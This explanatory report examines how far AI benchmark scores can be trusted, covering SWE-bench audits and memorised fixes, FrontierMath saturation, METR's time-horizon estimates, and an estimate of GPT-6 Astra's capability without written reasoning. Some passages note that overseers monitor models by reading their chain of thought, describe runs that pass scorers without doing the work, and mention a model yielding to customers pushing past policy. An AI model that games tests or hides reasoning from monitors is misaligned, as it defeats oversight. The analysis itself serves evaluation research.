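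Each of the 500 tasks describes a fault in an open-source program. The model passes if its repair passes hidden tests taken from the original programmers' repair. Three engineers reviewed every task in 2024, and *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, later put the error rate at 5–10%. For the new audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. In 35.5% of them, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

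The models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of original fixes, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone.

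Because of these leaks, the best models may have more left to gain than the earlier estimate of about 3 points. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which leaves 418 that may be sound. A score of 80.9% means about 405 passes, and the earlier estimate counted all of them toward the 418. But if 31 of them came from faulty tasks, the model passed only 374 of the 418 and has 44 tasks, or about 9 points, left to gain. The true number could be larger, because a model can also memorize the answers to sound tasks.

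A score near the top of such a benchmark supports only the claim that the model can produce repairs that pass about four fifths of these tests, by skill or from memory. A two-point difference between models may only reflect which model's training data contained more of the answers. A flat trend in scores does not show that progress in programming has slowed. In slides presenting their study, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable.

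Testing a model on new items can show how much its high score depends on the old ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. The company built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, because the model might have seen the original ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's perfect score was therefore a poor guide to its performance on new flaws, though the drop doesn't measure leakage from training data, since the new flaws may simply be harder.

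Replacing the whole benchmark doesn't guarantee that the new one is sound. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, but it later audited that benchmark too and found the broken tasks described earlier.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Tier 4 contains its research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in an early test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026 and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88%. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) says that by 12 September Astra had solved the last problem still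 unsolved by any AI, and that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated.

Errors and leaks could both have distorted this rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. GPT-5 Pro was tested on the uncorrected version. Even if it had actually solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 18 of 41, or 44%, so the corrections cannot explain the rise to 97.6%.

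OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If that division still holds, at least 13 of the withheld problems remained after the corrections. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of 41, so it must have solved at least 12 of those, which OpenAI's access to the other problems cannot explain.

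Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a much harder test, with 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has a budget of $300 per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. The table applies the saturation index to this test and to Tier 4, using the five models scored in each announcement.

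| Test | Items | Best score | Fifth score | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 0.18 | low |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 3% | 0% | 0.78 | high |

Tier 4 is nearly solved, but it counts as unsaturated on the index because its scores still separate Astra from the fifth model. The Erdős problems count as saturated even though models have barely started solving them, because four models all scored zero and can't be separated. But to judge how capable Astra is, an evaluator needs to look first at how close Astra's own score is to the ceiling, which the index doesn't measure.

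Together, the two tests narrow down Astra's level a little. It is above most of Tier 4 and, at $300 a problem, below most of the Erdős set. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Epoch AI got it to solve five of the 68. Some failures may also be due to the amount of work it takes to write a proof in Lean, since an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. There is a wide range of difficulty between the two tests, and neither has many problems in that range.

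## METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. By the spring of 2026 it was running out of tasks long enough to do so. On 8 May it published an estimate that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in METR's suite take a human expert 16 hours or more. The same day, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries these results: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

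The 16-hour figure is the length above which METR no longer trusts its test, not the statistical lower bound on the model's ability, which is 8.5 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. It expresses both model ability and task difficulty in human working time, rather than on the abstract scale used in item response theory. The method relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

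METR therefore starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 4 and 9 hours give √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate by a researcher or an outside expert. The contractors haven't worked on the projects before, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

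The evaluators then choose the model's tools and fix spurious failures on a separate set of development tasks, so that weak elicitation doesn't lower the result. After that, they do six independent runs on every task in the suite, each ending in a pass or a fail.

Some passes may not be genuine, because a model can satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff also look for them by hand. Several reviewers then decide which runs to score again. They also check that the model had enough computing budget to finish.

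The next step is to fit a curve. METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the steepness. A model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Similar tasks form a family, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. Sixteen variations on one task therefore count together as much as four unrelated tasks.

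The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The table shows the success rates this curve predicts.

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
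| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which makes the 50% point hard to locate. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% rather than 50%, and the steepness stayed the same, the 50% horizon would be nearly 24 hours instead of 12. An error of ten percentage points would not be unusual with a small set of tasks.

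The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new suite by resampling the old one. A program picks task families at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It picks tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way. It then fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite, but it does not cover errors in the human times or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

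### Few tasks at the long end

METR estimated the Mythos horizon with version 1.1 of its suite, which it adopted in early 2026. The suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. In its release notes, METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

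The change of suite affected the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6's predecessor, which METR measured with both versions.

| Suite | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Estimate for Opus 4.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 14 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Version 1.1 | 31 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The additional tasks lowered the upper end of the interval by nine hours, even though the model was the same. METR had expected something like this. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces the announcement of the first estimate, in which METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks rather than to the model's actual ability.

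Adding new tasks can also change the estimates. Under version 1.1, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. It also depends on the field. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reports in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

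### Why the interval is lopsided

Suppose a model solves three out of five tasks that each take an expert about 20 hours. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks is about 15% to 95%. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a 15% success rate on 20-hour tasks means a time horizon of about one hour, and a 95% rate means about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

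The rest of the suite rules out the low end of this range. A model with a one-hour horizon would fail about 70% of four-hour tasks, so a good record on those tasks rules out a horizon that short. Failures on tasks of 50 or 100 hours could rule out the high end in the same way, but the suite has no tasks that long. Hundreds of short tasks can't replace them, because Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks of under four minutes, and a model with ten times its horizon would do the same.

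The bootstrap reproduces this imbalance. If a program draws five tasks with replacement from the three solved and two failed ones, it misses both failures 7.8% of the time. In those draws the model appears to have solved every long task, and only its results on shorter tasks keep the fitted horizon finite. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of the draws exceed, so these draws largely determine it. The program misses all three successes in only 1% of draws, and even then the shorter tasks limit how far the estimate can fall.

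The evidence from six runs on each of the five long tasks is closer to five independent trials than to thirty. If all thirty runs were independent, eighteen successes would narrow the range of success rates from 15–95% to 41–77%. But a model that solves a task once tends to solve it every time. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of all sets of runs by one model on one task were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

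### What each of the three figures supports

The lower end of the Mythos interval is 8.5 hours, and only one in forty of the bootstrap's resampled suites would give a shorter horizon. If the task lengths and the fitted curve are about right, METR can say with high confidence that the model succeeds at least half the time on software tasks of this kind that take an expert 8.5 hours.

Sixteen hours is the limit of what the test suite can measure, and placing the model above it is METR's best guess. METR's wording implies that its best estimate was above 16 hours and that it did not think the exact figure worth publishing, so the estimate is right-censored. But the confidence interval also includes values from 8.5 to 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" does not hold with 95% confidence.

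The 55-hour figure supports very little, because no task is longer than 30 hours and any figure above that assumes the curve keeps the same shape where there is no data. It does not show, for example, that the model usually fails on 60-hour tasks.

These differences would matter for a capability threshold stated in hours. If the threshold were 8 hours, the result would show that Mythos had crossed it. If it were 12 hours, Mythos probably had, but a regulator who required 95% confidence could not conclude that it had. The result would not settle whether Mythos had crossed a 40-hour threshold, so a developer could not use it to argue that the model was safely below that level. Anthropic had to judge Mythos against its own capability thresholds, which were not stated in hours.

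In an online comment, Barry points out that METR tested an early checkpoint, a saved state from before release, which seems to have been notably less capable than the version Anthropic announced on 7 April. The lower bound of 8.5 hours should still hold for the later version if that version was at least as capable, but the upper bound doesn't apply to it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 before and after a correction

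METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had already shown how much a result could depend on a single setting. When METR added the model in February 2026, its software was fitting the curve with a penalty on large values of β. Such penalties are commonly used to prevent extreme results, but this one was a mistake and made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% later, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models, the horizon tended to come out too short.

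METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March. According to Barry, the change lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, so the original was at most about 15. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. An error of up to three hours is small compared with that interval, but a reader who followed only the headline figure would have seen the best model's horizon fall by up to a fifth, even though its answers had not changed.

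The upper end of the interval is higher for Opus 4.6 (66 hours) than for Mythos (55 hours), even though Mythos is the stronger model. This may be because Mythos made fewer slips on easy tasks, which would give it a steeper curve and make very long horizons less plausible. The upper ends therefore cannot be used to rank the two models. The lower ends are in the expected order, at 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 hours for Mythos.

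Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure of 12 hours literally and puts more weight on a count of solved tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. (The 31 tasks mentioned above include those of exactly eight hours.) Counting solved tasks doesn't require fitting a curve, and the result is hard to dispute provided the successes are genuine. It also shows how close the suite was to its ceiling, because there were only five of these tasks that the model never solved.

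### The missing top of the chart

METR's best-known product is a chart that plots each model's time horizon against its release date. In April 2026 critics complained that the chart cut off the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, so readers could not tell whether the model was on trend or a year ahead of it. The critics also argued that METR should buy more long tasks.

A member of METR's staff agreed that the intervals were wide, that METR should find a better way to show them, and that the suite could not accurately measure the horizon of Opus 4.6. He added that long tasks are hard to make even with money. But he disagreed that overlapping intervals make models indistinguishable, because most of the uncertainty is about the tasks, and all the models attempt the same ones.

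Suppose two models have true horizons of 4 and 8 hours, and the long tasks in the suite are easier than their human times suggest. The measured horizons might then be 6 and 12 hours. Both are 50% too high, but the second model's horizon is still twice the first's. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals include this shared error in full and overstate the uncertainty about which model is better.

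The reply is right about ranking models but helps little with thresholds, because a rule that applies at 16 hours depends on the absolute figure. Even for comparisons, Kwa calls the error bars only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. The shared error also doesn't help compare two models that solve nearly every task, because only a handful of tasks then separate them.

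The complaint about missing tasks predates Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, noted that the earlier suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that then determined the best models' estimates. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train on similar material and raise its model's score, perhaps unintentionally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concedes that most of the tasks behind the original results took people eight hours or less, and that METR would need much longer ones.

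### How far the estimate moves under other assumptions

Barry tested whether other reasonable analyses would change the results, mainly using Opus 4.6 because it was then closest to the end of the suite. One problem came from the easiest tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a single failure there makes the curve a much worse fit. Because models sometimes fail such tasks, the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

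Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This strictly better record lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. For a model near the ceiling, then, part of the 50% horizon comes from failures on trivial tasks, which should have no bearing on how well it handles a two-day project.

Other curves reduce this effect. Barry tried curves with thicker tails, curves that allow for a small failure rate on any task, and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted a model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a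 horizon of a little over 8 hours.

The human times are another source of error. Barry reckons that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could well take anywhere from 4 to 64. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, Barry adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. Barry has limited confidence in this figure and thinks the right correction for the best models could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

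| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with correction for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The private tasks are those whose text METR has not published. Most models have about the same time horizon with or without the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40% without them, mainly because it does especially well on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. A few tasks that a model happens to be good at can evidently change its estimate by hours.

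All of these figures are below 12 hours and within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. The bootstrap interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, but nearly every change Barry considered reasonable lowered the estimate. The upper end of 66 hours therefore does not mean that the true horizon is probably well above 12 hours.

METR leaves out failed human attempts because, Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. But if an expert gives up after ten hours, the task would probably have taken that person longer, so survival analysis can use the attempt as a right-censored value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

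The same analysis also estimated how uncertainty about human times affects the models' horizons. Including random errors widens the intervals by only 14%. But if METR's experts were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and the lower bound for Mythos would be 3.7 hours or nearly 20 hours instead of 8.5. Such an error wouldn't change the model's results on METR's tasks, only the human times used to convert those results into hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, so the chart is more reliable as a record of growth than as a source for any one model's horizon.

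Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems to re-examine the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their first model replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that is fitted to the data and never slopes down. Their second was a full item response model, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty and tasks in the same family resemble each other. Both models predicted results on tasks not used to fit them better than METR's approach did.

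The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task is barely harder for models than a 3-minute one, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less progress than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For the strongest models, which are well past the flat stretch, the new fits are almost the same as those from a logistic curve with shared steepness. The reanalysis therefore mainly corrects the account of progress in the GPT-4 era.

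It does give a reason for caution about longer tasks. The curve may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect a bend. Cotra suggests that it might bend because people can usually split a month of software work into parts that different colleagues do separately, which is much harder with a one-hour task. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, difficulty may level off, and a model that can handle 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. A small gain in ability could then take a model from 30 hours to 300. If instead coordination makes long projects disproportionately hard, the curve would steepen and horizons would grow slowly.

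Current data can't settle this. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 results. The curves matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### A further model above the suite

METR met the same limit again within weeks. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, describes how METR ran the next model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get an upper bound quickly, as in a rule-out evaluation. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not establish an upper bound.

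METR still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported that reading. METR's judgement is reasonable but less firm than a test result, since it relies partly on the trend continuing and partly on what Anthropic chose to share. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's later evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described such capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

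## GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning: an estimate that rests on assumed failures

METR responded to its shortage of long tasks by publishing a limit and a warning. In September 2026, another group of researchers faced the same shortage and used assumed results in place of the missing data. Their post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do when it must answer immediately, without the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, that normally comes first. The estimate matters because developers supervise models partly by reading that reasoning, and they cannot read steps that a model never writes down.

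The researchers' best guess is a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The lower end of the wider range is based mostly on Astra's answers, and the upper end on ten hypothetical benchmarks.

### A suite that Astra had nearly outgrown

The suite has 37 benchmarks and includes human completion times for the questions. In 31 of them, the short-answer set, the model's whole answer is one token (a word or part of a word). The other six require a longer output, still without reasoning. The researchers asked Astra each question once, compared with eight times for earlier models, and checked that it had used no hidden reasoning. They then corrected for lucky guesses, gave every benchmark equal weight, and fitted the same kind of curve as METR.

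Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, did so on four. The score rose from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning and from 54% to 98% on predicting the results of test cases. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKens, a similar kind of number puzzle, although these take people less time than many of the questions it got right.

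The time a task takes humans is therefore a poor predictor of whether Astra will succeed, and the fitted curve is nearly flat. Its steepness, β, is 0.28, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. On the short-answer set, the fitted success rate is 80% at one minute and 50% at 2.5 hours. Because the curve is so flat, a success rate five percentage points higher at 2.5 hours would double the horizon.

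The data constrain the result only weakly. The bootstrap median is 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to beyond the suite's range. With the six longer-output benchmarks included, the fitted horizon is 4.1 hours and the interval runs from 35 minutes to 1,157 hours.

The median is far above the fitted 2.5 hours, probably in part because this bootstrap also varies the human times. METR found that noise in those times tends to inflate the strongest models' horizons. The researchers also discarded 6.6% of the draws because the results were too uniform to fit a curve. Astra probably solved nearly every task in those draws, so the published interval leaves out some of the evidence for a long horizon.

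### The invented benchmarks

To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2, 4, 8, 10, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 and 96 hours. They gave each one 500 questions, the median size in the suite, and assumed Astra would get every question wrong. Refitting the curve to the 31 real short-answer benchmarks and the ten imaginary ones lowered the horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The bootstrap median became 23 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

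The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Task length | Real results only | With invented failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 2 hours | 52% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 42% | 14% |
| 96 hours | 27% | 4% |

The first curve predicts that Astra could give immediate correct answers to more than a quarter of the problems that take a person 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. This is absurd, so the researchers had good reason to distrust the curve. But the second curve does not match the invented results either, since it predicts 26% success on two-hour problems, where the researchers had entered zero.

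The two curves agree best on short tasks, where the suite has real questions. The 80% horizon changes only from 60 to 90 seconds. Reporting that figure instead would reduce the reliance on invented failures considerably, though its interval is still wide, from about half a minute to 4.5 minutes with the invented failures and from 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes without them.

The researchers also tried dropping the saturated benchmarks, which gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes. They say this is probably too low. Dropping those benchmarks is the same mistake as leaving out the people who reached the ceiling of a memory test.

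An appendix to the post makes a similar mistake. Only 16 of the 37 benchmarks have a usable horizon of their own, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging records of an AI agent's actions. The appendix puts their median at 2 to 3 minutes (the listed values give about 4) and recommends comparing it with GPT-5.5's overall horizon of 3.0 minutes. That comparison would suggest almost no progress, but Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 points higher on average. Four of its five largest gains came on benchmarks that the comparison leaves out.

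### How much depends on the invention

The researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of invented benchmarks and different task lengths for the shortest one. With three benchmarks starting at 4 hours, for example, the tasks take 4, 8 and 16 hours. The table shows some of their results, with the median horizon and 95% interval in each cell.

| Shortest invented task | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
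|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 h (8.7 min to 219 h) | 37 min (8.7 min to 5.2 h) | 18 min (7 to 48 min) | 13 min (6 to 28 min) |
| 4 hours | 1.2 h (9.9 min to 219 h) | 43 min (10 min to 5.1 h) | 24 min (8.4 min to 1.2 h) | 19 min (7.5 to 47 min) |
| 32 hours | 1.6 h (11 min to 219 h) | 60 min (11 min to 5.9 h) | 36 min (10 min to 1.8 h) | 28 min (9.4 min to 1.4 h) |

Across all 24 combinations tried, the lower end of the estimate stays between about 6 and 11 minutes, while the upper end ranges from 28 minutes to 219 hours. Astra's real answers therefore determine the lower end fairly well, but the upper end depends on the assumed failures. The lower end also depends partly on the assumed failures, since it is 13 minutes without them. It varies with the mix of real benchmarks too, and is 35 minutes for the full set of 37.

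The number of invented benchmarks affects the estimate more than their length does. Making the shortest task 32 times longer at most roughly doubles the median, but going from one benchmark to twenty cuts it to less than a third. This is awkward because people have some basis for judging whether Astra could solve a 32-hour problem at once, but no basis for saying how many such benchmarks the suite should have had. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had saturated.

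The bootstrap helps to explain the pattern. If it resamples whole benchmarks, as METR's resamples whole task families, it misses a single invented benchmark in 36% of draws. Those draws contain no invented failures to lower the horizon, so the upper end stays at 219 hours. With three invented benchmarks, the bootstrap misses all of them in only 4% of draws, and with ten it almost never does.

The ten invented benchmarks cut Astra's fitted horizon to an eighth of what it was without them. By comparison, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15% when METR capped all its task lengths at eight hours to see whether overestimated lengths were inflating its results.

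### A prior belief written as data

The invented failures do the same job as the prior that keeps the score of a perfect exam paper finite. The fit looks for the horizon h and steepness β that make all the results most probable. Each failure on a task of length t multiplies that probability by

1 − P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/t)^β)

This factor is close to 1 when the horizon is far below t, and shrinks as the horizon grows. If each of the ten benchmarks had contributed one failed question, the chance of failing all ten would be about 0.9% on the curve fitted to the real results and 29% on the refitted curve. Those ten failures would favor the refitted curve by more than 30 to 1, whatever Astra's real answers were. The invented failures count for much more in the researchers' fit, because each invented benchmark has the same weight as a real one and the ten together make up about a quarter of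 the total. The number of questions per benchmark, 500, does not affect this weight.

Writing a prior as data lets anyone see what it assumes and change it, as the sensitivity analysis does. But the bootstrap then treats the assumed failures as observed ones. The interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour accounts for a different selection of benchmarks, but not for the possibility that Astra would have solved some of the invented tasks.

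A commenter on the post asked what evidence supported the zeros. On the researchers' own curve, Astra should have solved about 37% of the invented questions on average, so the zeros did not come from the curve. One of the researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when so many benchmarks are saturated, and that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer ones. He added that three benchmarks of 32, 64 and 128 hours are enough to bring the median down to 60 minutes, and conceded that the method is "not super principled".

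The commenter was not persuaded. He would not have been surprised if Astra succeeded on 60% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and he thought it has no well-defined horizon of this kind. If it had one, he would say only that it was probably above 8 minutes.

Both sides are partly right. It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail a 96-hour problem, but not a two-hour one, because it already has a horizon of 2.6 hours on one real benchmark. The argument from puzzles is also weaker than it looks. The post lists chess among Astra's low scores, but Astra got 78% of the chess puzzles right, and failing at long sudokus would not imply failing at other kinds of long tasks. If the researchers had kept only the assumed failures that few would dispute, such as the three longest in the reply, the upper end of the estimate would have been 5.9 hours instead of 1 hour.

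Another way to stabilize the curve is to give every model the same steepness, the method that did best in METR's comparison. The steepness would then come partly from weaker models, whose success rates fall within the suite's range. The shared steepness would still be an assumption, and a doubtful one if Astra's abilities are unusually uneven, but it would be based on answers that models actually gave.

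The lower end of the interval is enough to answer some questions. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The lower end is at least 7 minutes in 22 of the 24 combinations, so Astra has very probably passed 7 minutes already. Whether it has reached 30 minutes is unresolved, because all but one of the intervals include that value.

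### The comparison on mathematics

The researchers say their estimate is in line with one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time to test and warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen the problems in training.

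This agreement does little to support the invented failures, because one figure covers mathematics and the other covers a mixture of 31 benchmarks with very different horizons. The suite's competition mathematics benchmark is a closer comparison. Astra solved 77% of its 897 problems, which gives a median horizon of 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41 minutes) without any invented data. The two mathematics estimates support each other, although leaked problems could have inflated both. The interval is also less reliable than it looks, because a direct fit to the same answers gives 15 minutes, just outside it.

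Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence on leaks. Subramani had suspected that OpenAI trained Astra on the test problems, so he wrote 24 questions, most of which require chaining several facts together. He asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each question at least 20 times, with no written reasoning. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and often much better, and he no longer strongly suspects a leak. His results suggest that the jump in ability is real, but they cannot show that the competition problems were new to Astra.

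Astra also often missed questions that Subramani estimates a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. A 30-minute horizon in mathematics therefore doesn't apply to other kinds of question, and a figure for one subject is easier to defend than one figure for all subjects.

Even in mathematics, the result depends on what counts as answering at once. In the time-horizon post's tests, adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each problem raised Astra's score from 77% to about 89%. The count gives the model more computation before it answers, without letting it write out any reasoning. If an evaluator allows the count, the 24-minute estimate is too low.

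## Estimating capability from the solutions when the scores are equal

METR's interval and the estimate for Astra both start from a list of passes and failures. But an evaluator can also keep the transcript of each attempt, which records everything the model wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. Two models with the same score can have very different transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of airline customer service. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on reliability, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when customers pushed for an exception to company policy.

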